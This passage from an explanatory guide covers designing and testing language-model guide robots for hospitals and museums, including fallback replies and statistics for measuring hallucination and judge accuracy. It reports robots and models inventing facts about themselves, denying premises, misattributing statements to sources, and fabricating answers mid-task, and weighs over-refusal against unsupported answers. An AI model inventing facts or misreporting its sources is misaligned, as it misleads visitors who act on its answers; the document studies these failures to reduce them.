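|---|---|---|
| All remarks judged correctly | 53.35% | 85.40% |
| Remarks to ARI that the model recognised | 31.33% | 91.00% |

With two options, 53 percent is little better than guessing, and a robot using only the text would have ignored more than two-thirds of what people said to it. The second column is probably somewhat optimistic for live use, because in the test people seem to have labelled where speakers were looking, while the robot in the clinic relies on a program that estimates this from camera images.

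The model also needs to know who said what. "I think it is London" followed by "Yeah... London" is agreement if two people are speaking, but hesitation if one person says both. The software should label each line of the conversation with its speaker, and either leave out remarks visitors make to each other or mark them as overheard.

Looking is an imperfect signal, because a blind visitor or someone studying a map may talk to the robot without facing it. A button avoids this problem and keeps out much of the background noise. Participants in Walker and colleagues' study turned on the microphone by tapping the robot's head.

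### What the robot sees, and what it misses

Walker and colleagues wanted their robot to answer questions about its own observations. Participants pushed Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, around an office and said the name of each area before entering it. The robot took a picture and recorded its position about every 1.5 seconds. An object detector then searched the picture for items on a fixed list and gave each one a probability.

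The software stored the rooms, pictures, objects and remarks in a knowledge graph that it kept updating. After the tour, a program turned the graph into sentences such as "Pepper may have also seen a computer", and a language model used these sentences to answer questions.

Participants talked to three versions and rated how factual each was, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 4.06 with the sentences and 3.44 with the same information as a list of short linked statements. Llama 2 scored 3.68 with the sentences. The difference between the two GPT-4 versions was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons.

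Most of the factual errors came from the detector. If it missed a plant, the text given to the model did not mention it. The Llama version tended to deny having seen objects that the text left out. It told one participant that it had seen no plants, and when the participant objected, it apologised and said that it had seen a bookshelf.

The robot also recorded some objects as being in the wrong room. When it took a picture through a doorway, the software could list an object in the next room as being in the room the robot was leaving. The room names had also gone through the speech recogniser, so the area called "survive" in one robot's records is probably a misheard name.

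Describing the detector's uncertainty in sentences worked well with GPT-4. The model used words like "may" and "might" 40 times when given the sentences, but only 6 times when given the list, although the list also contained the probabilities. Walker and colleagues found no "may" in the sentence version that the observations didn't justify. Llama 2 used such words only 8 times when given the same kind of text, so a builder has to check that the chosen model conveys the uncertainty.

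Someone also has to decide how high a probability must be before "may have seen" becomes "saw". One way is to take a few hundred pictures in the building, check the detector's results by hand, and use "saw" only for scores at which it is nearly always right. For objects the detector doesn't find, the text could say "The camera has not detected a wheelchair, but it often misses things." The robot can then say that it hasn't noticed one, rather than that there isn't one.

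### Why a persona leads to an invented biography

Pineda and colleagues' robot was an industrial arm that handed people pipes for an assembly task and used GPT-4o to make small talk. One participant asked whether it was the robot they had seen when walking past an archway one building away. The robot had no information about its location, but it replied, "Yes, that's likely me. I'm often around here."

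The prompt encouraged this kind of answer by giving the model some fun facts about the robot and telling it to generate other information about itself based on them. Most prompts are less explicit, but any persona makes such answers more likely. If a prompt describes a cheerful receptionist, the most likely reply to a question is one that such a character would give. In the text a model learns from, people who are asked where they work usually know. A friendly character is also more likely to agree with a guess than to question it. Pineda and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the exchange.

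They recommend telling participants after a study that the robot's statements may have been wrong. A visitor to a hospital or museum leaves without being told this, so a public robot has to get these answers right the first time.

A model can also talk as if it had no body. When a participant asked Walker and colleagues' Pepper to dance, it replied that "as a text-based AI" it couldn't, although it had just toured an office and gestured as it spoke. Descriptions of text-only assistants are common in training data, and a model given no facts about its body may repeat them.

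The remedy is a second fact sheet, about the robot. It should cover where the robot stands, whether it ever moves, whether there are others like it, and what it can and cannot do. ARI's prompt, for example, specified that the model had no access to patients' records or schedules. A persona can still set the tone, as long as the prompt also specifies that the robot has no age, family or past jobs.

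### Telling the model what the sensors know

The prompt for the invented hospital already states that the robot can talk but can't move, send messages or call anyone. A program could add the lines below, which are untested examples.

| Line in the prompt | When it appears | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Heard, with low confidence: "is the café still open". Ask the visitor to confirm. | The recogniser's confidence is below a set level. | An answer about the café for someone who asked about the cath lab |
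| Visitor B said this while looking at visitor A. | The camera software finds that the speaker is facing someone else. | An interruption, or an answer to a question meant for a companion |
| The camera detected one person and a suitcase one second ago. It often misses objects and cannot identify people. | The camera is working. | A claim to recognise someone, or a denial that something is there |
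| There is no camera input. You cannot see anything. | The camera is off, or its last picture is more than a few seconds old. | A pretence of seeing, like that of a museum robot that claimed to recognise a rock |
| You have always stood in this entrance hall. The hospital has no other robots. | Always | A claim to be a robot that the visitor saw elsewhere |

The program has to check the age of each reading. Otherwise, if the camera freezes, the last list of objects will stay in the prompt, and the robot will go on describing a suitcase that its owner took away an hour ago.

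The program can answer some questions without the model. For "Can you see me?", staff can approve one answer for when the camera is working and another for when it isn't, and the program can choose between them.

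## What the robot should say when the answer is missing

Robots in public places get many questions that their information doesn't cover. At the art exhibition in Warsaw, visitors could ask whatever they liked, and only about a fifth of the 727 questions that Kucia and colleagues collected were about the exhibition. Of the 727, 230 (31.6 percent) were incomplete, mostly because the software had cut visitors off. The robot should ask visitors to repeat incomplete questions, so those don't need a fallback reply.

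An android at a car museum received a similar mix of requests. In *Conversations with Andrea*, Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) describe the android, which used ChatGPT to talk to visitors at the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days in 2023. Only 580 of the 4,436 requests they analysed (13 percent) were about the museum or cars.

Most of the other requests don't need a fallback reply either. Visitors asked Andrea 1,608 personal questions, such as its name, age and favourite colour. They also made 818 remarks such as greetings and goodbyes, and 462 requests to speak another language, usually German. Together these made up 65 percent of the total, and a builder could handle most of them with approved answers and a fact sheet about the robot. The fallback reply is for the remaining requests, such as "Where is radiology?"

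### A reply can be on the subject and still be unsupported

The judge model rated 440 of the Warsaw replies (60.5 percent) as relevant to the exhibition. It also scored each reply from 1 to 5, and almost exactly 440 scored 2 or more, so the replies rated relevant seem to include some that were barely relevant. Only 235 replies, about a third of the total, scored 4 or 5.

Even a high score is no evidence that a reply was supported, because Kucia and colleagues didn't compare the replies with the exhibition's documents. The right reply can also score low because it has nothing to do with the exhibition. For example, if a visitor asked about tomorrow's weather, the robot should have said that it had no forecast.

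Even if all 142 relevant questions got relevant replies, at least 298 of the relevant replies went to questions that weren't about the exhibition. The model was instructed not to refer directly to the passages it received, so visitors could ask about one thing and hear about another without being told that their question had gone unanswered. In the invented hospital, this would be like the robot answering "Where is radiology?" with the lift's location.

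### Four replies to the radiology question

The table gives four ways to reply to "Where is radiology?" The second reply assumes the operator has added a staffed help desk to the fact sheet.

| Type of reply | What the robot says | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain abstention | "I don't have the location of radiology." | The visitor still doesn't know where to go. |
| Referral to staff | "I don't have the location of radiology. The staff at the help desk, opposite the entrance, can tell you." | The desk may be empty. |
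| Partial answer with the gap named | "I don't know where radiology is, or whether the lift goes there. The lift is to the left of the entrance." | The visitor may remember only the lift. |
| General conversation, marked as such | "I don't have the location of radiology. Speaking generally, radiology is where hospitals take X-rays and other scans." | The visitor didn't ask what radiology is. |

All four name radiology, in case the robot has misheard.

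The referral is the most useful reply here, but it also contains factual claims. The original two-sentence sheet doesn't mention a help desk, so a model that told visitors to ask at one would be hallucinating. The operator has to add the desk's location and hours to the sheet, and a program should switch to a different reply when the desk is closed.

Even a fixed fallback reply can be untrue. When Andrea's software failed, the robot apologised for a glitch and said, "Give me a second to sort my circuits and retry your request." In 63 of the 113 failures, the conversation had become too long for the model and the system worked again only after someone reset it by hand, so a visitor who waited and tried again would have got the same reply.

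A partial answer works better for a two-part question, such as one about the café and parking, than for this one. If the robot gives a partial answer here, it should first say what it doesn't know, since people may walk off as soon as they hear a direction.

General conversation needs the most care. On a screen, a label can mark text as general knowledge, but a robot has to say so aloud each time. Saying so also doesn't make every statement safe. If the robot says "Speaking generally, radiology is often on the ground floor," a visitor in a hurry would still go and look there.

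Szabó, Visuri and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation*, cite advice that Gunson and colleagues drew from a study of a robot host at a university: a public robot should concentrate on relevant information and offer open-ended chat only when someone asks for it. By that advice, a robot can tell a joke when a visitor wants one but shouldn't fill a gap in its information with small talk. Szabó and colleagues limited their own campus guide further, to greeting people, giving directions and passing the conversation to a smartwatch.

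### The case for strict restriction

A hospital visitor may miss an appointment if the robot names the wrong floor, but loses only a minute asking at the desk if it gives no answer. Løvlie (2026), a critic of strict restriction, provides some of the best evidence that people overlook a machine's errors. *If These Walls Could Talk* describes a study in which software labelling objects in an art museum's pictures called an image of open-heart surgery a guitar and a spear a flute. Many participants didn't notice such errors, and others began to doubt their own reading of the picture. In another study, many visitors trusted a system that claimed to detect their emotions more than their own memory of what they had felt.

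Those people could check the software's claim against a picture in front of them or their own feelings, but a visitor looking for radiology has nothing to check the robot's answer against. A sign warning that the robot can make mistakes would probably help little, because visitors still wouldn't know which answers are wrong.

### The case against it

Løvlie's main example is a chatbot at the National Gallery of Denmark that played the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. This is almost certainly the artist chatbot mentioned earlier, whose conversations an art critic called meaningless. Restricting it to selected sources made staff very confident that it wouldn't say anything false, but it couldn't say what the artist loved or hated, or what she thought of her contemporaries. The critic complained of "polite and profoundly bland answers". The museum printed cards with questions that the chatbot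 could answer, and talking to it began to feel like reading a list of frequently asked questions.

Løvlie sees this as a dilemma, because making such a chatbot more reliable can destroy the lifelike conversation it was built for. Løvlie doesn't fault the museum's engineering, since it used the best technique available.

A small experiment at the Workers Museum in Copenhagen compared ways of handling missing answers directly. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, Engstrøm and Løvlie gave ChatGPT three characters to play, all of them striking workers from the 19th century. Ten people talked to mannequins in the exhibition while a researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT. All three characters had instructions to answer from the museum's historical material, and they differed in what they did when it contained no answer:

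| Character | Instruction for missing answers |
|---|---|
| Lars | Say that he doesn't know and ask for a question about things that interest him |
| Jørgen | Move to a related topic that the material covers |
| Erik | None |

Most participants preferred Erik, whose replies were livelier. Lars couldn't say what his favourite food was or whether he had any pets, and people soon grew frustrated hearing the same sentence. The two museum educators in the test reacted the same way, although both had worried about misinformation beforehand.

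The researchers found no factual errors in the three characters' replies to 108 questions, but 10 replies broke the instructions. In several sessions, a character said that a statement came from the museum's material when it didn't. This is a problem for any robot that relies on the model to label answers from its general knowledge, because the model can mislabel an answer. It is safer for the software to add the label, based on whether the answer came from the fact sheet or from an open conversation.

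The test shows that a strict fallback reply can spoil a conversation with a character, but it is weak evidence about robots in general. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, eight of the ten were between 12 and 28, and none of them needed the answer for anything.

Some of the frustration may also have come from the wording. Lars asked for questions about his interests without saying what they were. ARI's older system in the memory clinic did better, because its tip mentioned directions and the menu. A builder could write two or three versions of the fallback reply that name what the robot can help with, and have the robot refer the visitor to staff after two abstentions in a row, though nobody seems to have tested this.

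The robot should avoid apologising when it doesn't have an answer. One group of 533 replies from the robot Andrea, about 12 percent of its total, consisted mostly of apologies for being a language model or for not understanding. Heisler and Becker-Asano suggest that Andrea might be more interesting to talk to if it apologised less.

### Telling visitors that it is fiction

Engstrøm and Løvlie propose changing what visitors expect instead of trying to make every answer reliable. A museum could present the character as partly fictional and tell visitors not to take its statements as fact. In a second test, they gave one character a historical novel to draw on and another a set of factual articles. Three 14-year-olds tried both characters. They preferred hearing personal stories but couldn't clearly say how the two characters differed.

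The novel was *Pelle the Conqueror*, about a poor farm worker's son. A character based on Pelle can name a favourite dish without misinforming anyone. Naming sushi would be out of character, but the mistake would matter less than if a voice speaking for the museum had made it.

Students at the National Museum of Denmark took the idea further with a chatbot that plays a fortune-telling Viking sorceress. The visitor picks a rune, and the chatbot recites a prophecy in verse, which the visitor can print on a postcard. Even if the prophecy doesn't come true, nobody could reasonably accuse the museum of spreading false information.

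In both designs, the visitor knows that the answer is part of a story. Neither was used to test whether a warning protects people who want facts, and Løvlie's examples of misplaced trust give reason to doubt that it does. Løvlie also accepts that safeguards become more necessary as a conversation turns to historical reality. The argument therefore applies only to a particular kind of exhibit and doesn't support letting a reception robot guess.

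### What errors do to trust

*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests people don't forgive a friendly robot's occasional mistakes. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper, which sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others.

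The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the robot and recorded how far it influenced their decisions. They also measured brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, and levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. The errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. When an expressive robot made errors, oxytocin rose, and the people with the highest levels trusted the robot least and took its advice least often. The researchers conclude that oxytocin levels reflected suspicion rather than affection.

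A builder therefore can't count on a lively face and gestures to make up for bad answers. If the result holds at reception desks, a visitor who notices one error may ignore a correct answer later.

But the participants could notice these errors as they happened. A visitor who is given an invented floor number finds out only after leaving the robot. People seem to lose trust over mistakes they notice but accept many others, so visitors can be satisfied with a robot that gives a lot of wrong answers.

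The experiment also didn't include a robot that admitted it didn't know something, so it doesn't show whether abstaining reduces a visitor's trust less than giving a wrong answer that the visitor later discovers.

### Hospital, ticket desk and art installation

In a hospital, it is better to restrict the robot strictly to the information it is given for anything about the building, appointments or health. The complaint that the Carl-Nielsen chatbot resembled a list of frequently asked questions with a voice matters little there, because that is close to what a visitor at the entrance needs. When the answer is missing, the robot should usually refer the visitor to staff.

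Errors at a ticket desk are usually less serious, but visitors still act on the answers, and may join the wrong queue or travel back for a tour that doesn't exist. Of the 44 visitors interviewed about Andrea, nine suggested using it at the ticket counter or a kiosk, and two said it shouldn't work at the ticket counter. Two others didn't want it to answer concrete questions, although seven thought specific questions were a good use for it.

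The robot should be strict about prices, discounts, opening times and availability. Referring a visitor to a member of staff is little trouble when one is a few steps away, and a cashier will often catch a wrong price before the visitor pays. The robot can be looser when talking about the exhibits, as long as it says which information doesn't come from the museum.

A robot has the most freedom to invent answers in an art installation, but only if visitors understand that they are talking to a fictional character. The Warsaw system played an artificial art curator, but its documents included 67 biographies of real artists and academy employees, so visitors had good reason to take what it said about those people as fact. Carl-Nielsen was also a real person, and if a chatbot made up her opinion of another artist, visitors might repeat it as history.

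Visitors will ask even a fictional character practical questions. If someone asks the Viking sorceress where the exit is, she should give the museum's approved answer or send the visitor to a guard, and she can do this without dropping the role. When Løvlie asked a chatbot playing a mummified Egyptian animal to talk like a pirate, it declined in character, saying it had to stay true to its "ancient Egyptian roots".

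Every setting gets both kinds of question, so a developer should choose the robot's reply based on what the visitor might do with the answer, as well as the type of building.

### What the model developers' rules say

An operator who uses a hosted model also has to work within its developer's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version lets developers, including a robot's operator, direct their own applications within boundaries OpenAI sets. It also requires the model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about.

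Under the previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly. If a user of a recipe app asks for sports news, the model should say that its expertise is cooking and offer help with that. If a shop's customer asks for a competitor's product, the model may redirect the customer to the shop's own goods, but its reply begins with "No". Jørgen's instruction in the Workers Museum left out the "No". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", so these points probably still hold, but an operator should check the current text.

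Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are more specific about what a model should say when it can't help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that operators may restrict the model to their own purposes, and that the model should generally follow a restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. For example, an airline may forbid the model to discuss the weather, and the model should then tell customers who ask that it can't discuss that.

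Some defaults apply whatever the operator instructs. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. When someone's life is at risk, it should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when playing a character. This matters for lifelike robots because nine of the people interviewed about Andrea had at first mistaken it for a real person.

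An operator may limit a Claude-based robot to its fact sheet, but shouldn't tell it to hide that an answer is missing. A prompt such as "Never admit that you don't know something" would conflict with the rule that the model should tell users what it can't help with.

An operator should also state the restriction outright, because under these rules Claude should generally help with questions that the operator's instructions neither cover nor exclude, within the spirit of those instructions. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service assistant for a software product answers a general coding question. By the same reasoning, a hospital robot told only to help visitors might explain how to prepare for a scan. OpenAI's recipe app declined the sports question without an explicit ban, but sport is much less related to cooking than scans are to a hospital.

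Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always do so. The documents don't cover other developers' models, such as the Vicuna model that ran on ARI or the Llama model behind Mira. An operator who uses one of those has to write the rules for admitting that information is missing and referring people to emergency services, and build them into the robot's software.

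## Testing the robot before it meets the public

Once the facts, the prompt and the fallback reply are in place, someone has to test how often the robot still goes beyond its information. Published tests of guide robots are of limited help. Garello and colleagues read the transcripts of Alter-Ego's museum tours and counted an answer as correct if the robot had responded "in a satisfactory manner". They don't describe checking the answers against the museum's texts. They also had no category for invented answers, so they probably counted convincing ones as correct.

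All 100 questions put to ARI were ones the robot was supposed to answer. The judge model in Warsaw graded replies for relevance, not for whether the robot's information supported them. None of these tests measured how often a robot answered when its information contained no answer.

### Six kinds of question

The plan below uses 300 questions. The shares are a suggested starting point and don't come from a study. The examples use the invented hospital's two-sentence sheet, though a real sheet would need to be longer to support 90 different answerable questions.

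| Kind | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 90 | "Can I get a sandwich in the café at ten?" | The café is open then, but the sheet doesn't list its food. |
| Unanswerable but on topic | 90 | "Which floor is radiology on?" | The fallback reply |
| Partly covered | 30 | "When does the café close, and is there parking?" | Four o'clock, and no information about parking |
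| False premise | 30 | "How late is the café open this evening?" | It closes at four. |
| Off topic | 30 | "Who won the match last night?" | The fallback reply, or small talk if the operator allows it |
| Follow-up | 30 | "And on Sundays?" after a question about the café | The fallback reply |

Two people should agree on the right response to each question before the test, because some questions are easy to misclassify. The sandwich question looks answerable, but the sheet covers only half of it, so it belongs with the partly covered questions. About half of the follow-ups should have answers on the sheet. Otherwise, a robot that refuses every follow-up will score well.

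Questions can also assume something that the sheet doesn't mention, such as "Is the chapel past the lift?" The robot should say that it has no information about a chapel. "There is no chapel" would be a hallucination, because a missing entry doesn't show that the place doesn't exist. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, call this mistake *premise denial*. They asked language models about features of the video game Minecraft that were newer than the documents supplied. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model replied that it was "not a recognized item" and would give 0 points, although the correct answer is 4.

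Their methods for writing questions would also work for a robot. They allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page, so that a few pages couldn't dominate the test. They discarded questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which might hint that the answer was missing. Each question also came with a short description of what the player was doing, which made the test harder. All ten models admitted ignorance more often without the descriptions. A hospital should therefore include questions like "We came in by the main entrance and my mother's scan is at two, so where's radiology?" as well as "Where's radiology?"

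The builder will use the test results to improve the prompt, and after a few rounds the robot may do well only on the test questions. A second set of questions of the same size, written by someone who hasn't seen the prompt, should stay unused until the final test.

### Freezing a conversation

A live conversation takes a different course each time, which makes follow-up questions hard to test fairly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, solved this for software agents by saving everything the model had received just before a risky moment, then giving different models the same input. In one saved conversation, the agent was asking a colleague for approval to delete some files when the colleague asked something the agent had no information about, and it replied "1-2 weeks". Depending on the model, 27 to 50 percent of replies to such questions were made up. The models are from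 2024 and early 2025 and were tested on office tasks, so the range is a poor guide to how a current robot would perform.

The builder of the hospital robot can save a conversation in which the robot has just given the café's hours, then test how it replies when the next question is "And on Sundays?", "Do they take cards?" or "Is it open at noon?" One saved conversation should contain a mistake by the robot, such as a wrong closing time, to test whether the robot repeats it. A few people should also hold whole conversations with the robot, because a saved conversation tests only the next reply.

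### In text, then through the microphone

The builder should first run the full set in text, which is quick and tests the model without the speech recogniser. The test should use the software version that will go on the robot, with the clock set to several times of day, including one after the café has closed.

Running each test once isn't enough. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero so that answers would repeat. They mostly did within a day, but not from one day to the next. One test case came out the same way in nine of ten runs, then the opposite way in all three runs six days later. Five runs spread over a week would reveal more than five in a row.

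For the spoken test, volunteers of different ages and accents record the questions, and a loudspeaker plays them from where visitors will stand. The builder should do this once in a quiet hall and once at the busiest hour. In the two noisiest areas of the maritime museum, Alter-Ego failed to understand once for every three visitors, compared with once for every 17 in a quiet area. These are small numbers, but some of the noise came from the museum's own audio installations, which a test in an office would have missed.

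The grader must score each answer against the question the person asked, not the robot's transcript of it. Otherwise, a robot that mishears "cath lab" as "café" will get full marks for giving the café's hours. If the robot answers a question correctly when it is typed but incorrectly when it is spoken, the fault is probably in the hearing or the timing, and rewriting the prompt won't fix it.

### What to count

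Three rates describe most of the robot's behaviour:

share of answers supported = answers with every claim supported / answers that make a factual claim

answered-anyway rate = unanswerable questions that get a factual answer / all unanswerable questions

false-refusal rate = answerable questions that get no answer / all answerable questions

A reply that denies the question's premise counts as a factual answer. A vague reply to an answerable question counts as no answer, because otherwise the robot could score well without saying anything useful. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) disqualifies such replies. In one of its examples, the user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the reply that the company "faced challenges" is true to the document but unhelpful.

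To choose between two versions of a robot, the operator needs a single number that reflects how harmful each error is. This applies the idea behind the penalty for wrong answers to a whole robot:

average cost per question = *u* × *c* × *h* + (1 − *u*) × (*c* × *w* + *f*)

Here *u* is the share of visitors' questions that are unanswerable, *h* is the answered-anyway rate, *w* is the share of answerable questions that get an unsupported answer, and *f* is the false-refusal rate. A false refusal carries a penalty of 1 and an unsupported answer a penalty of *c*. *u* should come from real visitors' questions, not from the test set, which deliberately includes extra unanswerable ones.

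Suppose 30 percent of visitors' questions are unanswerable. The two versions below are invented.

| | *h* | *w* | *f* | Cost if *c* = 15 | Cost if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Version B | 2% | 1% | 20% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

A hospital that considers an unsupported answer 15 times as harmful as a false refusal should choose B. A museum that considers it 3 times as harmful would narrowly prefer A. The operator should choose *c* before seeing the results, because it is easy to pick a value that favours a version they already like.

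### Scoring a question part by part

These rates don't fit a question like "When does the café close, and is there parking?" as a whole, because the robot should answer one part and abstain on the other. Mohammadi's pilot study, from November 2026, gives each part one of six verdicts. The replies below illustrate these verdicts with the hospital example.

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "The café closes at four." |
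| Answer plus claim | "The café closes at four every day." |
| Unnecessary withholding | "I don't have the café's hours." |
| Correct withholding | "I don't have information about parking." |
| Unsupported claim | "I'm not sure about parking, but hospitals usually charge." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss that", on grounds of safety or policy |

The second verdict is unusual. The café does close at four, but nothing on the sheet shows that it opens every day. A grader who could choose only "right" or "wrong" would probably mark the reply as right. The fifth example shows that a claim still counts when the robot admits uncertainty. Mohammadi also accepts silence as correct withholding, but a robot should meet a stricter rule, since a visitor who hears nothing about parking may think the robot missed the question.

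Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions, on subjects such as visas and university admissions, and supplied six selections of facts for each. Most of the incomplete selections contained a trap. In one, the facts said that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care as the applicant, but not what that entitlement was. A model could easily conclude from this that care was free for everyone. Similarly, a hospital robot that is told only where the lift is might add that it goes to radiology.

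Two small models answered each of the 30 cases five times. With no instruction about how to use the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 percent. Adding one sentence of instruction, to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, reduced these rates to 0 and 6 percent. With that instruction, Llama also withheld answers to 7 percent of the parts it should have answered.

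Most of the remaining errors overstated the facts. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified no. A hospital sheet with words like "usually" or "most wards" could lead to the same error, so the test should include questions about every sentence with such a qualifier. The study is small and one person wrote all the cases, but the scoring method doesn't depend on its results.

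### How many questions are enough

Suppose the robot gets through 300 questions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. A perfect score on 300 questions therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. In general, the highest rate still plausible after *n* questions without a failure is about 3/*n*.

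Only questions that could have produced the failure count towards *n*. Of the 300 questions in the set, 90 are plainly unanswerable, so even if the robot answers none of them, its true rate of answering such questions could still be as high as about 3.3 percent.

When there are some failures, the *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range for the true rate. Thakur and colleagues use it for their results too:

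(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed failure rate, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Three failures in 200 questions is a rate of 1.5 percent, for which the formula gives a range of about 0.5 to 4.3 percent. A robot that a supplier reports as "98.5 percent accurate" after such a test could therefore fail on as many as one question in 23.

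To show that its robot answers fewer than one in 500 unanswerable questions, the hospital would need to test it on 1,497 such questions with no failures. This is the smallest *n* for which 0.998ⁿ is below 0.05. Each failure the hospital allows makes the test longer.

| Failures allowed | Unanswerable questions needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 5,000 |
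|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 2,371 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 3,146 | 39% | 97% |

The third column shows that a robot twice as good as the hospital requires will usually fail the test, and only one about ten times as good will usually pass. The hospital also has to set the number of questions and allowed failures in advance. If it keeps adding questions until the result looks good enough, the 95 percent no longer holds.

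The questions must also differ from each other. Asking 150 questions in ten wordings each gives 1,500 answers, but a robot that invents a floor for radiology in answer to one wording will probably do so for others. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *k*, where *m* is the number of wordings and *k* measures how alike the results for one question are, from 0 to 1. If *k* is 0.5, the 1,500 answers give about as much information as 273 independent ones.

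A test of this size is feasible in text, because a person who spends 15 seconds on each answer can read 1,497 of them in a little over six hours. Writing that many different questions about one building is harder. Most hospitals will find it more practical to use approved answers for the subjects where one failure in 500 would be too many.

### Checking the judge model

A judge model saves people from reading thousands of answers, but it also makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which 252 were supported and 68 were not. The counts below were calculated from the percentages they report.

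| Judge | Agreed with people | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original instructions | 80.9% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised instructions | 75.9% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, revised instructions | 71.6% | 46 | 69 |

The judge that agreed with people most often was almost useless, because it approved nearly every response and most responses were supported. Approving all 320 would have agreed with people 78.8 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues chose the other two judges, using a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported responses.

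*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three judges in the table score 0.19, 0.31 and 0.32. None of these judges could confirm a failure rate of one in 500. If a robot gave 300 answers that were all supported, a judge with GPT-5's error rate would wrongly flag about 82.

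Those responses were long and based on long documents. One-sentence answers from a short sheet should be easier to judge, but the operator has to check that. Two people should each label about 200 of the robot's answers without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. At least 50 of the answers should be unsupported, even if someone has to write some of them. The operator then compares the judge's verdicts with the labels, separately for supported and unsupported answers. If the judge catches 45 of 50 unsupported answers, its true catch rate is probably between 79 and 96 percent.

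Separate figures matter because some verdicts are much harder to judge than others. In a check by Thakur and colleagues, a judge that decided whether a model had abstained, denied the premise or answered agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 96 percent of 70 responses. Mohammadi had more trouble with added claims. Kappa was 0.89 in a first round of 30 hand-labelled parts, but fell to 0.45 after "answer plus claim" was introduced as a verdict. Some of the disagreements were the judge's errors and some were Mohammadi's own. A new comparison with human labels is therefore needed after any change to the verdicts or to the judge's instructions.

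Changing the judge can also change which model scores higher. In the runs without the extra instruction, Haiku's answers beat Llama's by 10 percentage points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, Haiku was 2 points behind, a difference too small to matter. Sonnet also found many more added claims. In the runs with the instruction, switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the share of covered parts with an added claim from 2 to 17 percent for Haiku's answers and from 8 to 19 percent for Llama's. An operator should use two judges, preferably from different developers and neither from the same family as the robot's model, and have a person read every answer on which they disagree.

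Ready-made scores need the same check. RAGAS, a widely used set of tests for systems with retrieval, has a "faithfulness" score that measures how many of a response's statements the context supports. Mohammadi tried it on 20 responses, and it marked down all of them, including five that were fine. This was partly because it treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a robot tuned to raise this score would learn not to abstain.

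### What public benchmarks tell a buyer

Public benchmarks can help a buyer decide which models to try. FACTS Grounding gives models documents of up to about 32,000 tokens and tells them to answer only from the text. In Cheng and colleagues' December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1. The margins of error are two to three points, so second to fourth place are effectively tied. Newer models have come out since then, so buyers will need the live leaderboard for current standings. Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0 percent, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

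The scores also depend on the two judges described above. If they judge every response as they judged the 320, a model that never added anything would score only about 78 percent. More importantly for a robot, the documents contain what the user asks for, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model declines to answer when the information is missing.

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 666 conversations written by people, averaging eight turns, about subjects including banking and telephone services. The model reads each conversation up to a chosen question and then answers it. In 28 percent of cases, the documents contain only part of the answer or none of it. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, so the results are most useful to operators who run their own. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest, at 0.76 out of 1 when it received the right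 passages and 0.65 when it had to rely on a search. Reference answers scored 0.96 and 0.92 in the same two conditions.

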